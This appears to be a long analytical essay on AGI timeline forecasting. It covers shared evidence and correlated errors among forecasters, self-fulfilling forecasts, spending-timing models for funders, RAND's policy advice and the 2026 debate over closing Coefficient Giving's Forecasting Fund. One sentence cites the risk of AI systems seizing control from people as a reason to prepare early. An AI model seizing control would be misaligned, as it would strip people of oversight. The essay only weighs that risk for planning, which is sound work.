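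Shared measurements are probably the main reason the sources can be wrong together. METR's time horizon was the main evidence for the AI Futures Project's April update, and LEAP asks its panel to forecast the same measure. Crox's correction and the AI Futures Project's August forecasts both used Epoch AI's figures. If METR's tasks make AI look more capable than it is at ordinary work, several forecasts will be too early for the same reason. Test scores can also mislead everyone in the same way. Researchers found that GPT-4 could guess missing answer options from MMLU, a widely used exam benchmark, 57% of the time, which suggests it may have seen the test during training.

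Forecasters also learn from one another. According to the AI Futures Project's history, Kokotajlo moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 mainly because of an argument that Lifland and a colleague were developing. In mid-2024 Lifland moved his from 2038 to 2035, at least partly because he was spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project says, Kokotajlo chose a slower trend for coding uplift than the data suggested to him, partly out of respect for the views of Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Listening to well-informed colleagues is sensible and may make each forecast more accurate, but an outsider can learn less from forecasters' agreement once they have compared notes. For this reason, one reader of the August update seems right to prefer that forecasting groups keep a variety of views without pressure to conform.

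Shared funders are a weaker concern. Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have each supported several of these groups. A funder that takes AGI seriously may choose forecasters who do too, and may leave other approaches without money. But groups with these funders have published medians more than 20 years apart, so the funding hasn't made them agree about dates.

A reader can also mistake two reviews of the same evidence for independent sources. The RAND review cites *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), which it calls an independent European assessment, to show that the evidence converges. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* found it plausible that AGI would emerge between 2030 and 2040 or even earlier. RAND published that report too, and Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that it reviews the same evidence, so it adds a second team's judgement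 but very little new information.

The review is more convincing when it criticises the methods. Small teams build the influential models, and other researchers have made no systematic attempt to reproduce them. titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* model and Crox's grading of Davidson's are good examples of such checking, but they happened only because individuals chose to do them. An analysis of 95 older predictions found that experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts. Chapter 5 of the review rates the general shift towards earlier dates as a robust signal and any specific date as a weak one. It also notes that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. This is hard to reconcile with the summary's description of the methods as independent.

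### Forecasts that change what happens

A forecast of AGI can affect how soon AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues compare this with Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips. Chip companies later used it as a shared schedule, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

An early AGI date can attract money and researchers in the same way. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta planned to spend more than $300 billion in 2025, much of it on AI infrastructure. Some analysts treat such spending as evidence that AGI is near, but the companies that invest the most often make the boldest forecasts, so their spending doesn't independently confirm those forecasts. A company may also invest only because it fears falling behind a rival. People with a stake in AI companies also have a reason to push up the price of bets on early AGI in small prediction markets,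 since an early date helps their case.

Extra money may change the date only slightly. Effective compute has been growing about 10.7-fold a year, so if a forecast persuaded investors to double spending on training once, developers would reach any given level of effective compute only about three and a half months sooner. A lasting increase in the growth rate would have a larger effect.

Forecasts can also lead to precaution, which could have a much larger effect. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, and in July 2026 its publisher proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. The proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, would replace the race between companies with about a decade of slower, more transparent development. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee that September. If governments adopted the plan, then by forecasting early dates the team would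 have helped to prevent the events it described.

This is a good reason for the team to forecast what happens if nobody slows development, but it makes the forecast harder to score. After a deliberate slowdown, nobody could tell whether AI would otherwise have arrived by the forecast date. The best remedy is to publish the forecasts with and without a slowdown, along with the chance of a slowdown. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance by 2032 without a slowdown and 10% with one, and thinks a slowdown is 40% likely. Her overall chance is 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10%, or 40%. If she published only the 60%, she would look badly wrong after a slowdown, while a government that saw only the 40% couldn't tell how much difference she thought a slowdown could make.

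## How forecasts enter funding and priority decisions

An AGI forecast matters to a funder only if it could change what she pays for. It might help her judge which projects have time to finish, how quickly to spend, or which possible futures deserve most of her effort.

### A quick project or a slow one

Suppose a funder can afford one of two projects. Project A takes two years and has a benefit of 1 unit, while Project B takes eight years and has a benefit of 3. Neither has any benefit unless it finishes before AGI arrives. The funder gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within two years, so A's expected benefit is 0.9. If p is her probability of AGI within eight years, B's expected benefit is 3 × (1 − p), which is higher than A's if p is below 70%.

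| Chance of AGI within eight years | Value of A | Value of B | Better project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.9 | 1.8 | B |
| 60% | 0.9 | 1.2 | B |
| 75% | 0.9 | 0.75 | A |

A move from 40% to 60% would be big news among forecasters but wouldn't change her decision, while the smaller move from 60% to 75% would change it.

She can use the same arithmetic to decide whether a better forecast is worth buying. Suppose she is at 60%, and more research would leave her at either 45% or 75%, with equal probability. At 45% she would still choose B, but at 75% she would switch to A and gain 0.15. The research is worth 0.075 on average, about 6% of B's value. If it could only move her to 50% or 70%, it would be worth nothing for this decision.

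A funder with more money can support both projects. If each doubling of a project's budget adds the same benefit, and that benefit is proportional to the project's expected value, she should divide her money between the projects in proportion to their expected values. A then gets 33% of the money when p is 40%, 43% when p is 60% and 55% when p is 75%. The split changes gradually with the forecast, without a sudden switch from one project to the other.

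In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar calculation about writing a book. He thinks a book needs about five years to have much effect, including the time to plan, write and publish it. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps about 80% of its value. He used to think there wasn't enough time for another book. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time after allowing for AI timelines, because it is often several times better than the next one.

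These calculations depend heavily on the assumption that unfinished work becomes worthless when AGI arrives. If A and B each kept a third of their value after that date, A would be worth 0.93, and B would be worth 1 even if AGI were certain to arrive within eight years, so B would always be the better choice. A funder who expects people to make important decisions about AI after AGI arrives therefore has less reason to abandon slow projects, provided those projects would still be useful then.

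### How fast to spend

A funder must also choose between spending money now and investing it for later. Suppose her investments grow by 7% a year and her grants do no good after AGI arrives. A dollar she invests for a year becomes $1.07, but it can do good only if AGI hasn't arrived by then. If the yearly chance of AGI is above about 6.5%, the expected loss is larger than the growth, so she should spend now. A constant yearly chance of 6.5% implies a median arrival date about ten years away.

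In practice a funder shouldn't spend everything at once, because she would run out of good grants. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a model that allows for this. Its single funder pays for safety research and for influence over AI developers, and any unspent money grows. Both kinds of spending make the world better prepared. As preparation increases, the probability that AGI goes well follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, before it levels off. They use the model to find the spending schedule with the highest chance of success.

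These are the approximate shares of its money that the funder should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030:

| How hard it is to make AGI go well | Median AGI date 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

The bottom row gives ranges because the essay's figures are slightly inconsistent, but the pattern is clearer than the exact numbers. If the problem is hard and AGI is far away, the funder should save until it can afford enough preparation to reach the steep part of the curve, but if AGI is close, the funder has no time to save.

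Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders of AI safety were spending at most 3% of their capital a year, less than the model's optimal rate in any of these cases. The best schedule did 39% better than spending a constant 4% a year when the problem was of medium difficulty and the median forecast for AGI was 2030, but less than 2% better when the problem was hard and the median was 2050.

In 2022 a median of 2030 was eight years away, so the left-hand column now applies to someone whose median is about 2034, if the model's other inputs still hold. That is a big assumption, because those inputs include guesses about how much money funders have and how quickly extra grants become less useful. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes another model, in which the recommended spending rate never exceeds 5% a year, even with an aggressive timeline. Both models support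 spending faster when AGI seems closer, but their highest rates differ by a factor of seven, which is too much to base a budget on either.

A follow-up paper, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook 2022), estimates how much a funder gains by correcting a mistaken timeline. It compares a short timeline (median 2027) with a medium one (median 2039). A funder that goes from being nearly certain of the medium timeline to nearly certain of the short one improves its chance of success by about 40% by changing its spending. The opposite correction improves it by about 20%. Moving from 40% to 60% confidence in either timeline makes hardly any difference, so, as in the choice between A and B, a forecast helps most when the funder was confident in the wrong timeline.

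Faster AI progress can also be a reason to delay some work. Suppose a software project would take a research team 24 months today, but in a year AI tools will let the team work four times as fast. A team that waits a year will finish in month 18, six months before a team that starts now without ever adopting the tools. Waiting makes sense only for work that AI can speed up and that nobody needs sooner. It doesn't help with building trust between governments or training people who need years of experience.

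### Whether short timelines deserve extra weight

A person who thinks AGI is more likely to arrive in 2035 than in 2028 might still prepare mainly for 2028. Her choice should depend on the probability of each scenario multiplied by her leverage in it, which is the field's term for how much good her effort would do.

Work to prepare for AGI may achieve more if AGI comes soon, for several reasons. Few people would have had time to prepare, so each person's work would make up a larger share of the total. The likely developers, technical methods and political leaders are also easier to identify, which makes planning easier. The risk that AI systems seize control from people may be higher, leaving more risk to reduce. Planning for too early a date is also an easier mistake to correct, because people can usually change plans if the date passes but can't recover the lost years if AGI comes before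 they expected.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that these points leave out important advantages of having more time, which lets people raise more money, train more researchers and understand the problem better. Some slow work also has to begin now. Ord's example is AI governance, which Allan Dafoe was trying to establish as a research field about ten years ago and which now has hundreds of practitioners. The field would not be the same if that work had started only in the last two years.

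Forethought also estimates how good the future would be if people avoided an AI takeover and AI fully automated AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It estimates that the future would be worth 30–50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 scenario, mainly because a very fast transition could leave a few people with extreme power. It also estimates that the future would be worth 55–90% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2045 scenario, mainly because authoritarian countries, especially China, would probably have more influence by 2045.

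The example below shows how these estimates affect priorities. The probabilities are invented, and so is the assumption that, compared with the 2035 world, the same effort reduces takeover risk twice as much in the 2027 world and half as much in the 2045 world. The last column uses 40% and 70%, which are within Forethought's ranges.

| Scenario | Probability | Weight after allowing for risk reduction | Weight after also allowing for the future's value |
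|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 38% | 33% |
| 2035 | 50% | 48% | 57% |
| 2045 | 30% | 14% | 10% |

The 2035 scenario gets the most weight, though the early scenario still gets more than its probability alone would justify. If effort in 2027 were four times as effective as in 2035, instead of twice, the early scenario would get the most weight, with 49% against 43% for 2035.

The best scenario to prepare for also depends on what someone has to offer. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policy specialists should probably concentrate on the shorter end of a two-to-ten-year range, because they can start work immediately. It thinks funders should lean towards the longer end, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years. People trying to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups that use AI, probably have the most leverage if AGI is more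 than ten years away. The advice for researchers and funders is convincing even without the numerical estimates. The estimates are much weaker, because they depend heavily on comparing the value of very different political futures, and Forethought calls the work a rough research note.

Ord thinks governments and universities should do more to prepare for AI arriving early. He thinks people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more, but he isn't certain, because it is hard to know everything they are working on.

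### How forecasts have affected grants

Sometimes a decision-maker cites a forecast in a public document as a reason for a decision. In other cases an insider says a forecast mattered, but outsiders can't check the claim. People also infer influence when a decision follows a forecast and seems to fit it, but this is the weakest of the three kinds of evidence.

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* is the strongest public document about the speed of spending. Its first reason for making AI grants faster is that many experts now expect transformative AI sooner than they did, potentially within a few years. The writer's own timeline has also shortened, largely because of rapid progress in AI's abilities, the rise of AI coding agents, and AI revenue growth. This is good evidence that shorter timelines affected the pace of grants, but it doesn't show how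 much slower the grants would otherwise have been, or that any one published forecast made the difference.

The same organisation produced timeline reports earlier, when it was called Open Philanthropy, but their effect is harder to establish. Its work on Cotra's 2020 computation model and Davidson's 2023 extension shows that it wanted to estimate when advanced AI would arrive. It is reasonable to infer that the estimates affected its AI grants, but a staff member has said that it had no official view on AI timelines, so different grant-makers there may have used different dates, or none.

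Open Philanthropy (2023) also paid outsiders to challenge its views, offering $225,000 in prizes for six essays that could influence its thinking on AI timelines and risk. One question was how likely AGI was by January 1, 2043. The contest drew 135 entries, according to Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, and the funder gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute. The public documents show that Open Philanthropy was willing to change its mind, but the organiser later told a reader not to assume that the winning essays had moved the judges' views very much. The judges had looked for the best challenges to their views, so the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges were.

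The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT, a 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks. Its chief executive says the tournament partly inspired Coefficient Giving to later invite grant proposals for better AI benchmarks, and that the public invitation cites it. The forecasters had expected AI to master most existing benchmarks within a few years, and had found that progress on those tests wouldn't settle their disagreement about AI's effects. Both are reasons to fund different tests, even though the forecasters underestimated how quickly scores would rise. Readers can check the citation, but the claim about inspiration depends on what people at the funder told the institute.

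In 2026 Coefficient Giving raised that year's support for charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion. Its main stated reason was that it expected more donations in the coming years. A commentator concluded from the increase that AI wealth and short timelines were now setting budgets for bednets and vaccination. The expected donations may well depend on the value of AI companies, but forecasting them is different from forecasting when AGI will arrive.

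EA Funds, which makes grants from pooled donations, closed its Long-Term Future Fund in 2026 and launched a Transformative AI Fund. The old fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total. Its outgoing managers said they wanted to spend their time on other work, and that many of the grants they liked best created legal difficulties for the charity that hosted the fund. They also thought a new team should build its own reputation under a new name. They didn't give shorter timelines as a reason, although the new name suggests that these caused the change. They mentioned the fast pace of AI progress only when describing how the field had changed since 2017.

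The new fund wants to move quickly because it expects people who have become rich from AI to give away far more money soon, and it wants to help start organisations that can use it. It cites an argument that the next 12 to 18 months will be especially important for building enough of these organisations. Its forecast about donations could be right whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2045.

### Careers, company policies and official reports

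The head of the Forecasting Research Institute also says that 80,000 Hours uses timeline forecasts when it advises people on careers. The organisation's own publications support this, including its review of AGI forecasts and a 2026 interview with Ord. In his summary of the interview, Robert Wiblin gives Ord's median for transformative AI as 2038 and stresses that uncertainty doesn't entitle people to choose whichever timeline suits them. These publications don't show how many readers changed their plans.

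Two advisers who agree on AI timelines can still give opposite career advice if they disagree about how much work matters if timelines are short. Suppose a graduate could start work now or spend three years on a doctorate that would make her twice as useful each year afterwards. She thinks AI is equally likely to make her work obsolete in four years or in twelve. If she starts now, she contributes four or twelve years of work, an average of eight. With the doctorate, she contributes the equivalent of two or eighteen, an average of ten. The doctorate is better unless she thinks work in the four-year case matters more than three times as much as work in the twelve-year case.

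AI companies use forecasts less directly. Their safety policies generally require stronger protections when a model shows a dangerous ability, regardless of when that happens. A forecast can still help a company decide where to set the threshold and how early to start building the protections. The institute's chief executive says its research has informed such policies at leading AI companies. Most of this work has examined how much AI contributes to biological and cyber risks and how much various safeguards would reduce them. The details are mostly confidential, so outsiders can't tell which thresholds changed or whether the changes were improvements. The institute also has an interest in showing that its work is useful.

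According to the institute's chief executive, the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence for policymakers, also cites the institute's research. Anyone can check a citation, but it shows only that the forecasts were considered relevant. Showing that a forecast influenced a government would require a document or an official's account connecting it to a particular decision.

### RAND's advice to decision-makers

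Sarma and colleagues advise officials to ask how to prepare for several possible futures instead of asking when AGI will arrive. They compare this to how military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan because it is plausible and would be very serious, without first agreeing on its probability. They argue that agencies should likewise plan for both very fast and slower AI progress.

A common argument for concentrating on early AGI is that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues think this argument has some force but could justify almost any precaution. Early rules can also cause harm that is hard to see, for example by favouring large companies that can afford to comply or by discouraging research.

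A government needs less confidence in a forecast of early AGI to justify a project that would also be useful if AGI came late. Suppose it could build a centre for testing AI systems at a cost of 1 unit. Early AGI would cause a loss of 50 units, and the centre would reduce that loss by a tenth, saving 5. If the centre had no other benefit, it would be worth building only if the chance of early AGI were above 20%. If it also provided 0.5 units of benefit when AGI came late, the required chance would fall to about 11%.

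The RAND review recommends starting with projects of this kind, including technical expertise inside government, the ability to test AI systems, and international forums. Other policies depend more on when AGI arrives. Strict near-term safety requirements make most sense if AGI is close, while waiting to see how jobs change makes most sense if it is far away. Officials who choose such policies should write down the timeline they are assuming so they know when to reconsider.

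Officials should also use different evidence for different policies. For security, they should assess a model's capabilities before its release and plan for the earlier plausible dates. They should support research and infrastructure steadily, because stopping and restarting with each new forecast is expensive. Governments can base help for workers on actual job losses and wage changes, but they need years to set up retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance, so they have to begin before the losses appear.

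Sarma and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on events that would make officials reconsider their plans, such as AI completing multi-week software projects without human help or substantially automating more than half of AI research. But they warn against "trip wires" that would set off an automatic response. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to last for years, and no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. The right threshold is hard to choose in advance, and people argue about its importance once AI crosses it.

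The two pieces of advice are compatible if crossing a threshold leads to a quick review instead of a fixed response. Even then, somebody has to decide whether AI has crossed it. METR's figure of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview is far short of several weeks, but Redwood Research's estimate for easily checked software tasks is 20 times higher, which would make it 320 hours, or eight working weeks. An agency using this trigger needs to specify the kind of project, the required success rate and who will do the testing.

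The review's other main recommendation is to ask conditional questions about choices that officials face. Suppose a ministry is deciding whether to open a laboratory for testing AI models in 2028 or 2030. It could ask forecasters when AI will first be able to give a beginner substantial help in making a dangerous virus. A median answer of 2029 would seem to favor opening in 2028, but the ministry still wouldn't know how much the laboratory would help, because the company developing the model might test it itself or release it without letting the government see it.

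A more useful question is how likely a company is to release such a model by the end of 2031 without government scientists having tested it first. Forecasters would answer twice, assuming first that the laboratory opens in 2028 and then that it opens in 2030. If they say 12% and 30%, opening early reduces the risk by 18 percentage points. If opening early costs an extra $36 million, the ministry would pay $2 million per percentage point, which it could compare with the cost of other ways to reduce the same risk. If the answers are instead 28% and 30%, it would pay $18 million per point and should probably look for a better option, even though the median date for the dangerous ability is still 2029.

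The ministry should tell forecasters to assume that only its budget decision determines the opening date. Otherwise they might take an early opening as a sign of a recent accident and forecast a higher risk, even if the laboratory made people safer.

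## Whether forecasting has earned its funding

A ministry that pays for a conditional forecast can judge whether the answer was worth the price, but donors pay for most public forecasting in the hope that somebody will use the results. In 2026 the largest donor closed its forecasting programme, and a public argument followed about whether the money had achieved anything.

### The Forecasting Fund, 2024 to 2026

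Open Philanthropy funded forecasting long before it had a separate programme for it. Its AI governance team handled the early grants, which went to Metaculus, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) and ARLIS, a security research laboratory at the University of Maryland. In February 2024, Open Philanthropy announced that forecasting had become an official focus area with two full-time staff (Tereick, *New Grantmaking Program*, 2024).

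The team aimed to improve high-stakes decisions by persuading more decision-makers to use forecasts and by paying for accurate forecasts on questions that might affect their choices. Tereick said the team didn't yet know which kind of project was most promising, so it would probably fund several. The team also ran Open Philanthropy's internal forecasting, in which grant-makers predict what a grant will achieve.

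Two years later, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* offered about $8–10 million for AI tools to help people forecast and reason, with typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million. Applications closed on February 6, 2026. On February 25, the funder added a notice that it was winding down the Forecasting Fund. It would still assess the proposals, but expected to fund fewer than it had announced.

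The fund became inactive on March 30. On the fund's page, Coefficient Giving doesn't explain why it closed the fund or say how much the fund spent in total. It says that it still makes "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI, so forecasting projects may now have to compete for grants with other ways of making AI safer.

### The case for stopping

In late April, Abramovitch (2026) argued in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* that donors should go further. He had once been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold and had made tens of thousands of dollars on Polymarket, so he would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful.

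He thinks supporters start with forecasting and look for decisions it could improve, when they should start with a problem and ask what would help. He compares them to blockchain enthusiasts. By his estimate, the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and time, had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, which he thinks is enough for results to be visible. Animal welfare campaigners can point to hundreds of millions of hens living outside cages, and a malaria charity can point to about 200,000 lives saved. He sees very few cases in which a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision about something important.

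He also thinks donors have behaved as if they didn't believe in forecasts. If forecasts were valuable, he argues, donors would spend most of their forecasting money on paying skilled teams to answer important questions, or on subsidising markets on those questions. Instead, they have spent it on platforms and software. He thinks this is because forecasting is a game this community enjoys, and moving a market from 57% to 53% feels like useful work.

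The cultural explanation may be true of many forecasters, but people can enjoy useful work too. The lack of visible results is a better argument. One reader correctly replied that past waste is no reason to refuse a good new grant. If the first $100 million had produced only $10 million of value, and another $10 million would raise that to $30 million, the new grant would return twice its cost. But past results are some of the best evidence about what the next grant will do, so a donor would need a specific reason to expect such a large improvement.

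*Forecasting is not overrated and it's probably funded*, a reply posted a few days later, defends the spending on platforms by comparing them to Wikipedia, where donors would have got much less for their money by hiring teams of encyclopedia writers. The comparison works for cost, because adding a question to an existing platform costs little, but it works less well for quality. One commenter under Abramovitch's post had written Metaculus questions because he wanted the answers, but he usually got too few forecasts to change his mind. He thought donors should pay people to answer such questions, though he wouldn't pay for it himself.

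### Checking the $100 million

Abramovitch says he used totals from the funder's spreadsheets, but one of his examples was wrong. He wrote that the Swift Centre, a British organisation that makes forecasts for clients, had received millions for research and teaching. The centre replied that it hadn't, and that most of its income came from projects for organisations that wanted to use forecasts. He accepted the correction.

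Grant records confirm some of the other spending. The first figure in the table comes from Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, which reproduces the funder's description. The others come from Open Philanthropy's records, including *Sage software tools for forecasting*, *Metaculus forecasting tournaments* and a list of smaller grants to FRI.

| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
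| FRI | Science of forecasting, over three years | $6,305,675 |
| FRI | Science of forecasting and related work, over three years | $10,080,000 |
| FRI | AI expert panel, over two years | $1,071,000 |
| FRI | Project with forecasters who disagree about AI | $150,000 |
| FRI | Prize for its report on the XPT | $75,000 |
| Sage | Forecasting software | $550,000 |
| Metaculus | Tournaments comparing language models with people | $532,400 |

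These amounts add up to about $18.8 million. The two largest have very similar descriptions, so one could be an updated total for the other, which would reduce the sum to about $12.5 million. The table leaves out the earlier grants to Metaculus and ARLIS, so it gives only a minimum.

*Forecasting is not overrated* puts Coefficient Giving's total forecasting funding at about $50 million over close to a decade. It describes this as $10 million a year, but the average is closer to $5 million. Spending was well above that average near the end of that period. According to a commenter under Abramovitch's post, the Forecasting Fund granted $15.9 million in 2025.

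The estimates of $50 million and $100 million don't necessarily conflict, because the larger one also covers other donors and investments in companies such as Manifold. The larger estimate also depends on what counts as forecasting. For example, Open Philanthropy recorded the Metaculus grant in the table under AI risk. Counting Coefficient Giving's grants to Epoch AI would raise the total further. A total near $100 million is therefore plausible under a broad definition, though Abramovitch didn't publish a list of grants that adds up to it. Anyone who uses the broad definition should also count the benefits of Epoch AI's measurements, which many people use without looking at a forecast.

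### What confidential work can establish

Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, replied that outsiders can't see much of the benefit because most details of FRI's advisory work are confidential. In a later reply to Abramovitch, he said FRI mainly shows its case studies to its funders, who judge how valuable the work was.

A lack of known successes is weaker evidence against forecasting if successes are often kept secret. Suppose an outsider starts with a 50% probability that forecasting has improved important decisions. If it has, and successes are usually public, she might expect an 80% chance of having heard of a convincing one by now. Hearing of none would lower her probability to about 17%. If most successes stay secret, so that the chance of hearing of one is only 40%, her probability falls to about 38%. Secrecy alone can't raise it above 50%, because that would take some evidence that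 the hidden successes exist.

The funders have such evidence, although it comes from an organisation that wants their money. Coefficient Giving gave no reason for closing the Forecasting Fund and kept making some forecasting grants, so the closure does not show how the funders judged that evidence.

An independent reviewer could better assess forecasting groups' private cases, and Abramovitch offered to sign a confidentiality agreement. Eva Vivalt, an economist who works on the Social Science Prediction Platform, suggested in the discussion with Abramovitch that the groups pool these cases and roughly estimate what each was worth. She was willing to tell an outsider about the cases she knew.

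The reviewer would have to find out what each client planned to do before seeing the forecast, because a client can truthfully say that a forecast informed its decision even if it would have made the same choice anyway. The reviewer would also need to judge whether any change was good. Abramovitch suspected that helping AI companies make decisions might do more harm than good, and a list of influential clients wouldn't show whether it does.

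### A fair comparison

Rosenberg thinks FRI should be compared with policy think tanks and with organisations that publish data for everyone, such as Our World in Data, rather than with malaria nets. That is reasonable, because research of this kind does good only through other people's decisions, which are hard to count. But he also says most attempts to measure what think tanks achieve have disappointed him. If donors don't know how much good a think tank does, they can't decide whether to fund a forecasting group by learning that it does about as much.

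FRI has set targets for prominent citations, but a citation doesn't show that anyone acted on the forecast. Abramovitch wanted the institute to estimate how much money was at stake in each decision and how much its work had increased the chance of the change.

Another critic in the discussion with Abramovitch pointed out that very little of Rosenberg's defence would remain without the parts about AI. The critic argued that forecasting should therefore compete with other spending on AI safety, which they considered a higher standard. Rosenberg agreed that this was broadly the right comparison, since most of the institute's funding had gone to projects about AI. He argued that donors and governments are spending billions on AI policy and should spend a small fraction of that on testing the beliefs behind it. This is a good argument for spending something on forecasting, but it doesn't help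 decide between $2 million and $20 million a year.

Vivalt suggested a more useful measure, which is the share of an organisation's spending that forecasts inform and how much they change it. She was confident that people in the field could name interested organisations that together spend over $100 billion a year, though she expected the vast majority of them to make no substantial use of forecasts. A forecasting budget of $15.9 million a year would pay for itself if the forecasts made that $100 billion of spending 0.016% more valuable.

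Abramovitch distrusts calculations that multiply a tiny percentage by a huge number, because people are bad at estimating tiny percentages. He is right about the 0.016%, which nobody could distinguish from zero, but its components are easier to check. Suppose forecasts reach programmes worth $500 million, change how a tenth of that money is spent, and make that portion a third more valuable. The gain is about $17 million, slightly more than the cost. If they change only a hundredth of the spending, the gain is less than $2 million. Someone with access to the programmes' records could find out which figure is closer to the truth. Doing the same for a think tank's advice would give donors the comparison Rosenberg wants.

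### When accuracy changes a decision

A grant-maker at Founders Pledge, which advises donors, also replied to Abramovitch. The grant-maker is a superforecaster and has supported forecasting projects, but sees little value in making good forecasts slightly more precise, because no important institution would act differently on a forecast of 63% than on one of 65%.

Some simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose a precaution would prevent a $100 million loss. At a price of $30 million, it is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 30%. An error in the forecast does harm only if this threshold lies between the forecast and the true probability. If every threshold from 0% to 100% is equally likely, a two-point error has a 2% chance of leading to the wrong choice. The wrong choice then costs $1 million on average, because the threshold is on average one point from the true probability.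 The expected cost is 2% of $1 million, or $20,000. In general, it is half the square of the error multiplied by the possible loss:

| Forecast | True probability | Expected cost of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 65% | $20,000 |
| 55% | 65% | $500,000 |
| 25% | 65% | $8 million |

The third error is 20 times as large as the first but causes 400 times the loss. Donors should therefore care more about improving forecasts that could be badly wrong than about refining good ones. Several past AI forecasts were far off, so making AI forecasts more accurate could still be worth a lot.

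Small differences between forecasts can also matter for rare disasters. Suppose a precaution would prevent human extinction from AI and cost 1% of the loss it prevents. It would be worth buying if the risk of extinction were 3%, as the XPT experts estimated, but not if it were 0.38%, as the superforecasters estimated.

Even a large change in a forecast may be useless to somebody who can't act on it. In its request for proposals, Coefficient Giving gave the example of a candidate's chance of winning an election rising from 45% to 60%, which doesn't clearly affect most people's choices. It asked applicants for forecasts that could guide action, including conditional ones, so it had recognised part of Abramovitch's objection before he published it.

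Abramovitch thinks a decision-maker could simply ask three smart people. Vivalt replied that this is a kind of forecasting too, and that people know small groups work well because researchers tested them. In her team's work, averaging a group's forecasts reduced the mean squared error by about 60%, and further adjustments reduced the remaining error by about 60%.

These figures partly support both of them. Suppose 40% of each person's squared error is shared by everyone and the rest is independent. Averaging three people then removes 40% of the error, two-thirds of what an unlimited crowd would remove. Five people achieve 80% of the crowd's improvement, and ten achieve 90%. So three people provide most of the benefit of a crowd, as Abramovitch says. But the further adjustments cut the crowd's remaining error from 40% to 16%, and three friends wouldn't know how to make them without the research.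 Vivalt's evidence comes from social science, where researchers can check forecasts against study results, so the same adjustments may not work for the date of AGI.

### The process and the reasons

The Founders Pledge grant-maker would rather fund the habits that produce good forecasts than the forecasts themselves. One of the organisation's recent large grants started a forecasting practice at an international security think tank. Almost everyone the grant-maker interviewed beforehand saw good forecasts as a side effect and expected the main benefits to come from writing useful questions, breaking an argument into parts and finding out exactly where colleagues disagree.

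The executive director of the Swift Centre, a former British Treasury official, similarly says that the most useful moment comes when two people in the same room discover that their forecasts are 40 percentage points apart. Words like "likely" may have hidden the disagreement until then.

If the reasoning is the valuable part, the usual platforms are badly designed to produce it. *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* argues that forecasters' reasons and models are often worth more than their final numbers, but that most of this value gets lost. FutureSearch has a commercial interest in this claim, since the piece promotes its product for supplying such reasons, but other evidence supports it. One active Metaculus user stopped explaining his forecasts after noticing that other people moved towards them when he did, which lost him his advantage. When an AI tournament required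 three comments from each participant, most wrote very short ones.

This defence has a weakness that the grant-maker doesn't discuss. Teams could write clear questions and compare their views without a platform, a tournament or a Brier score, so the benefits of the process don't justify most of what donors have bought. Teams may still need scores, because they can argue carefully for years and never learn that their probabilities are wrong. But scoring requires only a simple record of forecasts and outcomes.

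### Why decision-makers ignore forecasts

The Swift Centre agreed with Abramovitch that forecasting had probably received too much money, and said the vast majority had gone to the wrong things. It would spend a few hundred thousand dollars to keep platforms such as Metaculus running as a public service, and much more on people who work inside institutions and help officials use forecasts. It says donors never funded that kind of work. On this view, Abramovitch is judging forecasting by the results of research and tournaments, when the work most likely to change decisions has not had a fair test.

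For example, the centre's executive director says that the Bank of England and the team that trains about 50,000 British policy officials had expressed interest a couple of years earlier. He couldn't find money for the workshops or for the six months it would take to get through procurement. He later worked on a funded study of what prevents officials from using forecasts, although he thought he already knew the answers.

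He describes several obstacles. Senior officials often don't know which risks they should ask about, so a precise answer to somebody else's question doesn't help them much. A minister's staff may send back a memo as too technical if it contains a bare percentage, and he worked with ministers who couldn't read a graph properly. Political decisions also depend on much besides accurate predictions. He would count it as a success if officials used structured reasoning to write a better memo, even if the final version contained no probabilities.

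Inkling Markets and Cultivate Labs, which run forecasting systems for other organisations, have worked with more than 150 companies, government agencies and think tanks since 2006. Their founder says that clients left because too few employees took part or because managers didn't use the results, and never because the forecasts weren't accurate enough. Low participation and unused results reinforced each other, since employees saw little point in forecasting for managers who weren't listening.

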